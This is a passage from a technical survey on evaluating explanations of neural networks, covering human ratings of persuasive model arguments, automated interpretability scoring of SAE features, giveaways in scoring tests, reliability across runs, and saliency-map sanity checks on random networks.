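In two studies, people judged wrong answers that a language model had defended. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took 100 multiple-choice questions about social situations and everyday facts, and kept the right answer and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. People then read one or both arguments and rated how plausible the answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Palta and colleagues collected 3,000 ratings and compared them with earlier ratings of the same answers without arguments.

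The table shows how the arguments changed the average ratings. The first number in each cell is for social situations and the second for everyday facts.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for the answer | −0.26, −0.44 | +0.47, +0.45 |
| Argument against the answer | −1.39, −1.08 | −0.49, −0.45 |

On common-sense questions, where raters could judge the answers for themselves, people rated right answers lower when they came with supporting arguments. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes it seem open to doubt. People still rated right answers above wrong ones when both had supporting arguments, but the gap was more than 40 percent smaller than without arguments.

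The other study, *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), showed 205 people an AI's answers to exam-style questions in subjects such as medicine, business and law. Each person saw 40 answers with explanations, and 30 of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

| Main reason for the rating | Share of ratings, wrong answers | Share of ratings, right answers | Average trust, wrong answers | Average trust, right answers |
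|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Own knowledge | 19.9% | 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 |

When people relied on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost exactly as much as right ones. When they relied on their own knowledge, they trusted right answers 1.29 points more. This is what the invented example would predict for raters with low and high $v$, although these people were checking the answer, not the model's reasoning. Fan and colleagues didn't assign people to these groups, so other differences between the groups may contribute to the result. People also trusted wrong answers about a point less on easy questions than on hard ones, which fits the same pattern.

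Fan and colleagues were simulating an attacker, so they removed the explanations that sounded least trustworthy before the experiment. A developer who shows users only the best-rated explanations applies the same filter without meaning to deceive anyone. The study doesn't measure how much trust the explanations added, because nobody saw the answers without them.

In both experiments, people found many of the models' arguments convincing, even though none could be a faithful account of how a model had arrived at its answer. The researchers had chosen the answers. GPT-4o argued for and against the same ones, and in the study by Fan and colleagues a Llama model justified whichever answer it was given.

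### Ratings of concept sets

Ratings of discovered concepts raise the same problem. ConEx, a tool presented by Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, explains an image classifier's outputs in terms of concepts such as "yellow beak". It finds the concepts for each class in three steps:

1. GPT-4o lists typical attributes of the class, such as "floppy ears" for golden retrievers.
2. A separate program looks for each attribute in images of the class and marks where it appears.
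3. A filter keeps attributes that appear in at least 15 percent of the images and that pass a threshold for how well the marked regions cover the object.

For each remaining concept, ConEx then computes a direction in the classifier's activations. It averages the activations for image regions that show the concept and subtracts the average for regions that show other concepts.

Elisha and colleagues asked people to rate the concept sets for ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes on a ten-point scale. The average scores were 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well the concepts matched the class. Choosing the classes at random rules out one kind of cherry-picking. But the researchers report no ratings for another tool's concept sets or for deliberately false ones, so it is hard to say whether these scores are high.

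The classifier also barely affects which concepts are chosen. At most, its prediction determines which object in the image the concepts must cover. Imagine two classifiers that recognise golden retrievers equally well, one by their coats and the other by the lawns they tend to stand on. ConEx would produce much the same concept set for both, and people would rate the two sets the same. The ratings mainly show that GPT-4o can describe a golden retriever and that people recognise the description.

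The filter makes this worse. It would tend to remove a background cue such as a lawn, which covers none of the dog, even if the classifier relied on it, and the remaining concepts would then look more sensible. Elisha and colleagues go too far in concluding that the ratings demonstrate practical utility for human auditors, since the participants rated the concepts without auditing anything.

In another test, 58 people saw an image with one concept highlighted and picked the matching concept from five candidates. They were right 72 percent of the time with ConEx, compared with 58 and 34 percent for two older tools. This test is better evidence than the ratings because its answers can be marked right or wrong and it compares ConEx with other tools. But it still measures legibility, meaning how easily people recognise the concepts.

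Elisha and colleagues test faithfulness separately. In one test, they reveal or hide the pixels that an explanation marks as important and measure how the classifier's output changes. For one classifier on ImageNet, ConEx scored 59.1 for revealing pixels, where higher is better, and 8.5 for hiding them, where lower is better. The best of eight other methods scored 58.0 and 9.5. In a version that reveals or hides whole concepts, ConEx led the best other method by about three points for revealing and one point for hiding.

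They also used FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds whose parts researchers can remove one at a time. ConEx scored 0.64 for correctness and the next best method scored 0.61. This score is 0.5 plus half the average rank correlation between the importance a method assigns to each part and the effect of removing that part, so 0.64 means a correlation of only 0.28. For this test, they gave ConEx the five body parts as its concepts, so the result gives little information about the concepts it finds for itself.

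These tests give some evidence, independent of the ratings, that ConEx's explanations track the classifier. Elisha and colleagues could connect the tests to the ratings by having people rate individual concepts and checking whether removing the concepts rated clearest changes the output most.

### Why legibility still matters

Legibility is still important. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* that researchers often put fidelity to the model ahead of whether users can understand the explanation. Their example is a classifier that detects fake product reviews. Real and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, so a shopper learns very little from highlights of the words that influenced the classifier, even if the highlights are accurate.

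Researchers interviewed ten people about how they judge reviews, then had a language model write explanations around the cues they mentioned, such as whether the reviewer describes a real experience in detail. Another 166 people compared these explanations with highlighted words. The written explanations did better on understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and help with decisions.

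This is good evidence that shoppers find such explanations easier to use. But Naveed and colleagues designed them to match how people already think, which would raise the ratings whether or not the classifier works that way. If the classifier relied on punctuation, shoppers would still like a paragraph about missing personal detail, even though it would mislead them. The explanations need a separate faithfulness test before anyone treats them as accounts of how the classifier works.

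Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that an explanation must be both faithful and usable. People can't safely act on an unfaithful one, and a faithful one may be too technical to act on at all. One way to express this is to multiply the two qualities instead of adding them:

$$\text{value} = L \times F$$

By this measure, explanation A from the invented example scores 0.27 and B scores 0.40. A perfectly faithful explanation with a legibility of 0.1, such as a printout of the model's weights, scores 0.10. Multiplying is only a rough guide, but it prevents a high score on one quality from making up for a near-zero score on the other. A developer could set a minimum level of faithfulness and then use ratings to choose among the explanations that reach it.

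### Designs that separate the two

To find out whether ratings respond to faithfulness at all, researchers can shuffle the explanations. Each person rates some explanations that belong to the case in front of them and some that belong to another case. Both kinds come from the same method and read equally well, so in the invented example legibility cancels out:

$$R_{\text{true}} - R_{\text{shuffled}} = v\,(F_{\text{true}} - F_{\text{shuffled}})$$

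If the true explanation has a faithfulness of 0.8 and the shuffled one 0.1, the difference in ratings is 0.56 for a rater with $v = 0.8$ and 0.07 for a rater with $v = 0.1$. If the ratings don't differ, either the raters can't detect faithfulness or the method's explanations are no more faithful than shuffled ones. Either way, a high average rating is no evidence that the method works.

It is better to swap explanations between similar cases, such as two photographs of cats that the model classified for different reasons. If an explanation that mentions whiskers appears beside a photograph of a lorry, people will reject it without knowing anything about the model. Kaur and colleagues avoided this problem by rearranging the names on a single chart, which left its appearance unchanged.

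Researchers can also write deliberately false explanations and ask people to choose between a true and a false one. The two should be equally easy to read, which a separate group of people can check beforehand. Raters who can't tell them apart will choose the true one about half the time. Researchers need a model whose workings they know, or at least an experiment showing that the false explanation is wrong. The advantage over shuffled explanations is that researchers can make the false ones as convincing as possible.

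A fuller version uses four explanations of the same output, one for each combination of easy or hard to read and true or false. Suppose the easy-to-read explanations have a legibility of 0.9 and the hard-to-read ones 0.5, while the true ones have a faithfulness of 0.8 and the false ones 0.3. If truth raises the average rating by only 0.05, then $v$ is 0.05 / (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.1. This would mean that these raters could hardly check the model, and that their preference between two real methods would mostly reflect how readable the methods' explanations are.

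The remaining approach is to raise $v$ by showing people how the model behaves before they rate explanations, but it matters which behaviour they see. The students in Hase and Bansal's experiment knew the model's outputs on the original inputs, and every explanation they rated was written to fit those outputs. A harder test would have people use an explanation to predict the model's output on a changed input, then show them the actual output before asking for a rating. Someone who had just relied on an explanation and predicted wrongly would have a reason to rate it lower.

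Asking people to make their own judgement first can also help. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made the best decisions when they had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation. A similar approach works for AI judges. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports tests of ten such models on answers with persuasive explanations. Telling the models to answer the question themselves before judging raised their rejection of wrong answers by 13 percent, and telling them to judge conservatively raised it by 25 percent, though the effects varied between models. Both instructions help a judge decide whether an answer is right, but to decide whether an explanation is faithful, a human or AI judge still needs to see what the model being explained does.

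## Scoring explanations with language models

Testing units with people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models instead. One model, the explainer, is given examples that activate a unit and writes a short description. Another, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the unit is active. The unit's autointerpretability score is the accuracy of these predictions, measured against the unit's real activations, as in the experiments with people. But the score also depends on which passages the scorer is given and how a program prepared them.

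### Predicting every activation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They showed GPT-4 passages in which a neuron of the much smaller GPT-2 was active, and asked for a short description of what the neuron responds to. They then gave GPT-4 the description and passages without the activations, and had it predict the neuron's activation on each token. OpenAI, where they worked, released descriptions and scores for every neuron in GPT-2 and called them imperfect.

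This test is known as simulation. Its score is the correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat a_t$, over all the tokens $t$ in all the passages:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means they are no better than chance. Strong activations dominate the score. Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, although the scorer missed the weaker activation. A description that covers only a neuron's strongest trigger can therefore score well.

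The choice of passages adds to this effect. Bills and colleagues mixed the passages that most strongly activate a neuron with random ones, which gives the strongest activations far more weight than they have in ordinary text. Random text alone would contain few activations, so a stable score would require many more passages.

### Cheaper tests with yes-or-no answers

Simulation, which predicts a number for every token, is expensive. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. Simulation would cost about $3,600 if the scorer handled a whole passage at once, and $18,700 if it predicted one token at a time. The cheaper version needs probabilities that the providers of the best closed models don't reveal.

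They argued that most of this effort is unnecessary for SAE features. A feature is off on nearly all text, so a good description mainly has to distinguish the passages where it is on from those where it is off. They recorded each feature's activations over 10 million tokens of text, then gave Llama 40 activating passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and had it write a description. Describing a million features this way would cost about $200. They also proposed several cheaper tests for scoring the descriptions, two of which have become common.

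In detection, the scorer predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer predicts whether they fit the description. In passages that activate the feature, the marked tokens are ones on which it fired. In the other passages, a program picks which tokens to mark. Detection would cost $588 per 100,000 features and fuzzing $676.

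Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature fires on the word "bank" only in texts about rivers, and its description is "the word 'bank'". The description picks out the right token in every activating passage, so it may do well on fuzzing. In detection, the scorer would wrongly accept passages about money that contain the word, if the test includes any.

A common way to score yes-or-no answers is balanced accuracy, which gives activating and non-activating passages equal weight however many there are of each:

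$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{activating passages accepted}}{\text{all activating passages}} + \frac{\text{other passages rejected}}{\text{all other passages}}\right)$$

Suppose a fuzzing test has 20 activating passages and 5 others, and the scorer is right on 18 of the 20 and 4 of the 5. Its balanced accuracy is ½(0.90 + 0.80) = 0.85. A scorer that always output "yes" would be right on 80 percent of the passages, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

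*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses a fourth measure, purity, which comes from an evaluation framework called FADE. A language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept, as 0 (not at all), 1 (partly) or 2 (clearly). The researchers discard the passages rated 1 and rank the rest by how strongly they activate the feature. For each passage that expresses the concept, they calculate the share of passages ranked at or above it that express the concept. Purity is the average of these shares. If only the passages ranked first, second and fourth express the concept, purity is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3, or about 0.92. The third passage lowers the score because it activated the feature without expressing the concept. Purity therefore helps test whether a feature responds *only* to the described concept.

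To compare these scores with human judgement, Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 descriptions from 1 (unrelated to the text) to 4 (describes the activation of the tokens), each on at least five passages. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. The correlation was only 0.32 for a method that takes even less compute, which compares numerical representations of the description and the passages. The ratings are better evidence than most because people judged the descriptions against actual activations, but with 81 descriptions, fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection could be due to chance.

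Paulo and colleagues also found that the examples shown to the explainer affect the descriptions it writes. Descriptions based only on top-activating examples were concise and good at ruling out passages where the feature was off, but they often failed on weaker activations. Descriptions based on examples from the whole range covered more but were sometimes too broad to mean much. A test that uses only the strongest activations can't detect failures on weaker ones, just as tests with extreme images couldn't show whether people understood a unit's weaker responses.

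### Passing the test without a description

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, December 2026) reported that several widely used tests reveal their own answers. The largest set of tests came from Neuronpedia, which stores the results of past fuzzing runs. A typical run for a GPT-2 small feature has 20 activating passages of 17 tokens and 5 other passages, as in the example above.

The number of marks can give away which passages are activating, because the program chooses marks differently in the two kinds of passage. In an activating passage, it marks each token whose activation is at least 30 percent of the highest in that passage. In each of the other passages, it marks as many tokens as the average number with *any* activation in the activating passages, rounded up. If a feature is usually active on three tokens but strongly active on only one, the activating passages will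 have one mark each and the others three. On average, activating passages had 1.9 marks and the others 3.6.

A scorer that knows how many marks the non-activating passages have can therefore identify them by counting marks, without reading the description or the text. Suppose that one of the 20 activating passages in the example has the same number of marks as the 5 non-activating ones, so counting misclassifies it. Counting then has a balanced accuracy of ½(19/20 + 5/5) = 0.975, compared with 0.85 for the scorer that read the description and the text.

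Chen found nearly the same result on real data. Across 1,001 stored runs covering 500 randomly chosen features, the count rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had done the scoring. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them and confirmed them by applying a copy of the scoring code to every run.

The comparison is a little unfair to the language models, because Chen gave the rule the number of marks on the non-activating passages. A version without this information assumes that this number equals the largest number of marks in the run, and it scored 0.905. Chen devised this version after seeing the data, then fixed it before testing it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On 27 runs from a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, the original count rule easily beat the language models, 0.981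 to 0.794, but the results were too uncertain to show whether the second version also beat them.

The position of the marks can also reveal the answer. The program cuts most passages so that the strongest activation falls on the ninth of the 17 tokens, and it rarely marks the ninth token in the others. Answering yes whenever the ninth token was marked scored 0.979. The current version of delphi, Paulo and colleagues' software, no longer centres its passages by default. But it always marks the same position in non-activating passages, and Chen could score 0.978 on such items by checking only that position.

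Simulation has similar problems. On the stored Neuronpedia passages, predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others gives an average correlation of 0.732. Chen also examined 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, for which GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160. A predictor given each passage's true average activation, but no information about individual tokens, would have scored 0.288. So even a score much higher than GPT-4's would not show that a description identifies the right tokens, because the score could come entirely from predicting which passages activate the neuron strongly.

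### Comparing real and shuffled descriptions

Chen proposes a rule for when a score counts as evidence about a description. Before running the test, researchers list simple rules that ignore both the description and the text, such as counting marks. Let $S_{\mathcal G}$ be the best score that any of them achieves on the test items. If $f$ is the scorer, $e$ the real description and $\tilde e$ a description shuffled in from elsewhere, the score is evidence about $e$ only if

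$$\mathrm{score}(f; e) > S_{\mathcal G} \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{score}(f; \tilde e) \le S_{\mathcal G}$$

The first condition is that the scorer must beat the score achievable from the layout of the items alone. The second is that it must not beat that score when given the wrong description. In the invented fuzzing test, a score of 0.85 fails the first condition because the count rule scores 0.975 using only the layout.

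Chen tested whether any scorer could do better on fairer items, using 64-token passages cut from ordinary web text with the activation at a random position in each. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Over 49 features, its predictions had an average correlation with the true activations of 0.331 given the real descriptions and 0.013 given shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019. Rules based on position scored close to zero.

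This shows that a language model's score can depend almost entirely on the description when the items themselves contain few clues. Chen ran the shuffled control on simulation with other scorers, not on the models used in the stored fuzzing runs, so the result may not apply to the scores on Neuronpedia.

In a separate experiment, Chen copied the positions of the marks in activating passages onto the non-activating ones, so that counting marks was no better than guessing. When Llama 3.1 70B scored the items again, its balanced accuracy changed by only 0.001, so it evidently hadn't needed the original difference in marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had scored the same original items, may have relied on such a difference. It accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when their middle token was unmarked, though such passages may also be harder to judge. Chen couldn't test it on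 the corrected items because Google had since retired the model.

A score that fails Chen's rule may therefore come from a scorer that did exactly what it should. The failure means only that the test can't prove it. This is still a good reason to build better tests, and Chen recommends four changes:

- reporting the best simple rule's score beside the language model's
- cutting passages at random positions
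- choosing the marks for both kinds of passage in the same way
- for simulation, reporting how well the predictions rank tokens *within* a passage

### Whether published rankings still hold

Comparisons between features or dictionaries could still be right if a giveaway raised every feature's score equally. Chen tested this in two ways and did not show that any published ranking was wrong.

One test compared Jev's scores for the same 49 features on the stored passages and on the fairer ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. The stored scores also had a correlation of 0.51 with the middle-token rule's scores, so they were related to position, but less strongly than to the fairer scores. The result did not count as harm to the rankings under the standard Chen had set in advance. It is hard to know how sensitive the test was, because when Chen planted an extra position clue in the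 data, Jev's scores rose but their order barely changed, which left little reordering to detect.

The other test compared two dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B, with about 131,000 and 16,000 features. Paulo and colleagues had reported median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for the larger and 0.73 for the smaller. Removing the giveaway marks changed the gap by only 0.004 with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. But in Chen's rerun the smaller dictionary scored slightly higher, both with the original marks and without them, by a margin that could be due to chance. The giveaway doesn't seem to explain the published gap, but the gap may not be reliable.

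### Running the same evaluation twice

Even a test without giveaways is of little use if it produces different scores each time. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores change when researchers vary parts of the procedure that have nothing to do with the dictionary. They aimed for about 250 features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and used Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout. They varied four things:

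- the corpus: the Pile, a web collection called C4, Wikipedia, or computer code
- the draw: five random selections of ten passages from a feature's top 100
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording: the original description or one of three paraphrases

Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

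The numerator is the variance due to stable differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score when researchers repeat the test under different conditions. If these variances are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues count as good. They count anything below 0.5 as poor. An estimate can fall slightly below zero when one feature's scores vary as much as the scores of different features.

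In each cell, the first number is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

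Paraphrasing a description changed its score little, except in fuzzing, but drawing new passages changed it a lot. For one Pythia feature, five draws led to nearly identical descriptions, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Checking only whether the descriptions agreed would have missed this variation.

Low reliability across corpora is easier to excuse, because a feature for legal language may be harder to describe from computer code. But results also differed between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text.

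Some of the numbers in the table probably exaggerate the problem. On Pythia, average simulation scores for the five draws ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. Independent random draws for more than 200 features should produce much closer averages, so the draws may also have differed systematically. The simulation prompt also elicits one number per passage instead of one per token, so each correlation is computed from few data points. Average fuzzing scores on Pythia were only between 0.53 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. With so little difference between good and bad features, almost any noise would produce a low ICC. This may be why fuzzing looks so poor here even though it matched human ratings best in the study by Paulo and colleagues.

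Rankings give evidence that a shift in the average can't explain. Van der Ben and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring features from one draw, $T_A$, and from another, $T_B$, and measured their overlap:

$$J = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{|T_A \cup T_B|}$$

They divided this overlap by the overlap expected from two random lists. With 240 features, two random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average. For simulation, detection and purity, the lists from different draws overlapped about as much as random ones, or less. When only the wording changed, however, the overlap for simulation and detection on Apertus was more than 40 times that expected by chance. A researcher who runs one draw and studies the ten best features in detail may therefore be choosing them largely by luck.

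Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs on each language model and divided the variation in scores among the four procedural choices and the SAE design. The design accounted for at most 3 percent of the variation in seven of the eight combinations of model and metric. The exception was detection on Apertus, for which they report 11 percent in one place and 15 percent in another. The design's small share is a serious problem for anyone comparing scores from different papers. It is less serious for a study that scores two dictionaries with the same procedure, though the result may still depend on which sample is drawn.

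The paper suggests repeating an evaluation with several draws before interpreting it, and looking for an ICC of at least 0.5 and top lists that overlap at least twice as much as chance. The experiments covered one scorer and one layer of each model. Other setups may be more stable, and repeating the evaluation would show whether they are.

### False descriptions with high scores

A description can be wrong even if its score is stable and free of giveaways. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons that GPT-4 had written and Bills and colleagues had released. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on all text that refers to the concept and on no other text. For example, the claim that a neuron responds to years would be wrong if the neuron stayed off for "1987"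 or fired on a price.

Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had a causal role in how the model used the concepts, and found little or none. The standard for errors is strict, since few neurons respond to every instance of any concept, but a plain label such as "years" implies that the neuron does. Simulation tests seldom include the near misses that would expose these errors, because most of their random passages are about unrelated topics.

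Low scores can also mislead. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes Gemma-2-9B produce words associated with reputation. Its detection score was 0.6, because the feature activates wherever such a word is likely to come next, and those passages share no simple pattern. They therefore added intervention scoring, which strengthens a feature, lets the model generate text, and measures how much that text raises the probability a scorer model assigns to the feature's description. Features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than features with high ones. A dictionary's average fuzzing score may therefore understate how many of its features have a clear role.

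### Features that miss their own concept

Detection also scores descriptions too highly when a feature responds to only some instances of a concept. Suppose one passage in 10,000 is about watermelons and a feature fires on half of those. The activating passages in the test will all be about watermelons, and the chance that 100 random non-activating passages include even one about watermelons is about 0.5 percent. The description "watermelons" will therefore almost certainly get a perfect score, although the feature misses half the cases.

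To measure a feature's sensitivity, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short excerpts that activate the feature and had it write ten new texts of the same kind. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which the feature fires. They left out any description of the feature because an overly broad description could by itself make the feature fail the test. In early trials, adding automatic descriptions did make the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

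When the test was applied to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most features did well. But of the 1,347 features with an autointerpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6 percent) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 (2 percent) that fired on a fifth or fewer. The problem affects a minority of well-scored features, but it matters to anyone using one of them to detect harmful requests.

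GPT-4.1-mini may have written unsuitable texts, so Tian and colleagues had people compare texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. The raters judged 79 percent of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 percent of actual activating texts. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from the features rather than from unsuitable texts.

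One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "mathematics" stays off wherever a more specific one such as "algebra" fires. The Arabic-script feature that stayed off at the prefix "al-" while another feature fired looks like a similar case. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, which have more features to divide a concept among. These figures apply only to fairly common features that still fire on short excerpts, which were 2,061 of the 10,000 that Tian and colleagues sampled.

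To separate the quality of a feature from the quality of its description, Paulo and Belrose (2026) also score features without generating descriptions, so a poor explainer can't make a good feature look bad. Other work tests the measures themselves. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen et al., 2025) puts evaluation methods into one framework and adds sanity checks. Chen's shuffled descriptions also test the measures, as do comparisons with random networks, some of which score close to trained ones.

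### Agreement among models and human judgement

If no single score is reliable, researchers might look for agreement among several. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows three explainers' descriptions of the same feature, each scored by fuzzing, detection and the similarity of numerical representations. The explainers were Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Llama also produced the fuzzing and detection scores, so these could share its blind spots, and the tool can't show how much a different scorer would change them.

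Three interpretability researchers used the tool to sort the 16,384 features of a Gemma-2-9B dictionary. They judged some features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. The categories included "well-explained" and "noisy activation" (the feature's examples have no coherent pattern). Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8.

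Sorting by scores alone identified only 10 percent of the noisy features and labelled 58 percent of them as well explained. The individual researchers' results, including the classifier's labels, identified between 67 and 87 percent of the noisy features. But they identified only 55 to 75 percent of the well-explained ones, compared with 84 percent for the scores. Each researcher's results were only slightly more accurate overall than the scores, mainly because the classifier generalised poorly from their judgements. The reference set also reflects one author's view of where one category ends and another begins, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that many features with acceptable scores looked incoherent to people who read their examples.

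Agreement among explainers also influenced the researchers. One read the shared descriptions before looking at the examples and later reversed three judgements. The two who formed their own interpretations first did not have this problem.

The researchers also found faults that no score for a single feature could reveal. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Both features' descriptions were accurate, and the researchers noticed the arbitrary split only when one of them compared the two sets of examples.

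## Comparisons with random networks and random features

An accurate description of a feature isn't necessarily evidence of anything the network has learned. Before training, a network's weights are random. If a tool finds equally clear features in an untrained network, or draws equally convincing heatmaps for it, its results on the trained network aren't evidence of what that network learned. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, attribution, probing, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible-looking explanations of random networks.

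Researchers can run the usual tool on a random network to test whether a result depends on what the network learned, or run a partly random tool on the trained network to test whether the result depends on what the tool learned. In both cases, the random version is a null baseline that the real method should beat.

### Heatmaps of networks that learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heatmaps from trained image classifiers with heatmaps from the same classifiers after destroying what they had learned. The classifiers were Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothes.

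In one test, the researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from output to input, and drew a new heatmap after each layer. They also randomised single layers and left the rest intact. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. It memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels but was no more accurate than chance on new images. An attribution method that gives the same heatmap for this network as for one trained on the correct labels can't be explaining how images relate to those labels.

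The methods they tested included these:

- The gradient measures how much the output changes with a tiny change to each pixel.
- Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values as it works back through each ReLU.
- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
- Integrated gradients does much the same with gradients averaged along a path from a blank image to the real one.
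- GradCAM uses gradients to weight the activation maps of the last convolutional layer.

| Method | Heatmap after randomising the weights | Heatmap after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes |
| GradCAM | Changes | Changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Stays almost the same | Changes, but still highlights most of the digit |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Looks similar, but positive and negative scores are scrambled | Looks similar, but many signs change |

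With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original heatmap stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores but fell to about zero almost immediately when they included the signs, so someone who looked only at the bright regions would have missed the change.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither a model nor training data. Some of the heatmaps looked very similar to that output. People expect an explanation of "bird" to highlight the bird, and an edge detector does this by marking the bird's outline.

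A network with one layer and a random filter shows how edges can appear without learning. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are on. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform region, so the gradient is constant there, but both change at an edge.

Multiplying the gradients by the input makes the heatmap trace a handwritten digit whatever the network has learned, because background pixels have the value 0. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8. With gradients of 0.5, −0.3, 0.7 and 0.2, the heatmap is 0, 0, 0.63 and 0.16. With random gradients of −0.2, 0.6, −0.4 and 0.5, it is 0, 0, −0.36 and 0.40.

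### Objections to the randomisation test

A heatmap may stay the same when a random network replaces the trained one because the correct heatmap is the same for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture. A trained network should rely on the digit, and a random one may respond to it because nothing else is there.

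They therefore built tasks in which the trained network had to ignore part of the picture. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label depended only on the espresso. The trained network's heatmaps highlighted the espresso, while a random network's covered both photographs. This was true for both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, so guided backpropagation can depend on the model after all.

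The researchers mainly judged example heatmaps by eye, though here they knew which photograph the heatmap should highlight. The evidence also doesn't show that guided backpropagation is informative on ordinary photographs. If the heatmap of a bird looks the same for a trained and a random network, a user still can't tell from it what the trained network learned about birds.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. One common way to compare two heatmaps $A$ and $B$ is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, computed on small patches:

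$$\mathrm{SSIM} = m \cdot \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

The factor $m$ compares the averages of the two patches and is never above 1. The second factor uses their covariance, their variances and a small constant $c$. A lower SSIM means randomising the network changed the heatmap more, which counts as better. But a worthless method that returns fresh noise every time would score extremely well, because two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance near zero. If each has a variance of 0.05 and $c$ is 0.0009, the second factor is only about 0.009. The gradients of deep networks are also noisy, which may be partly why they score so well.

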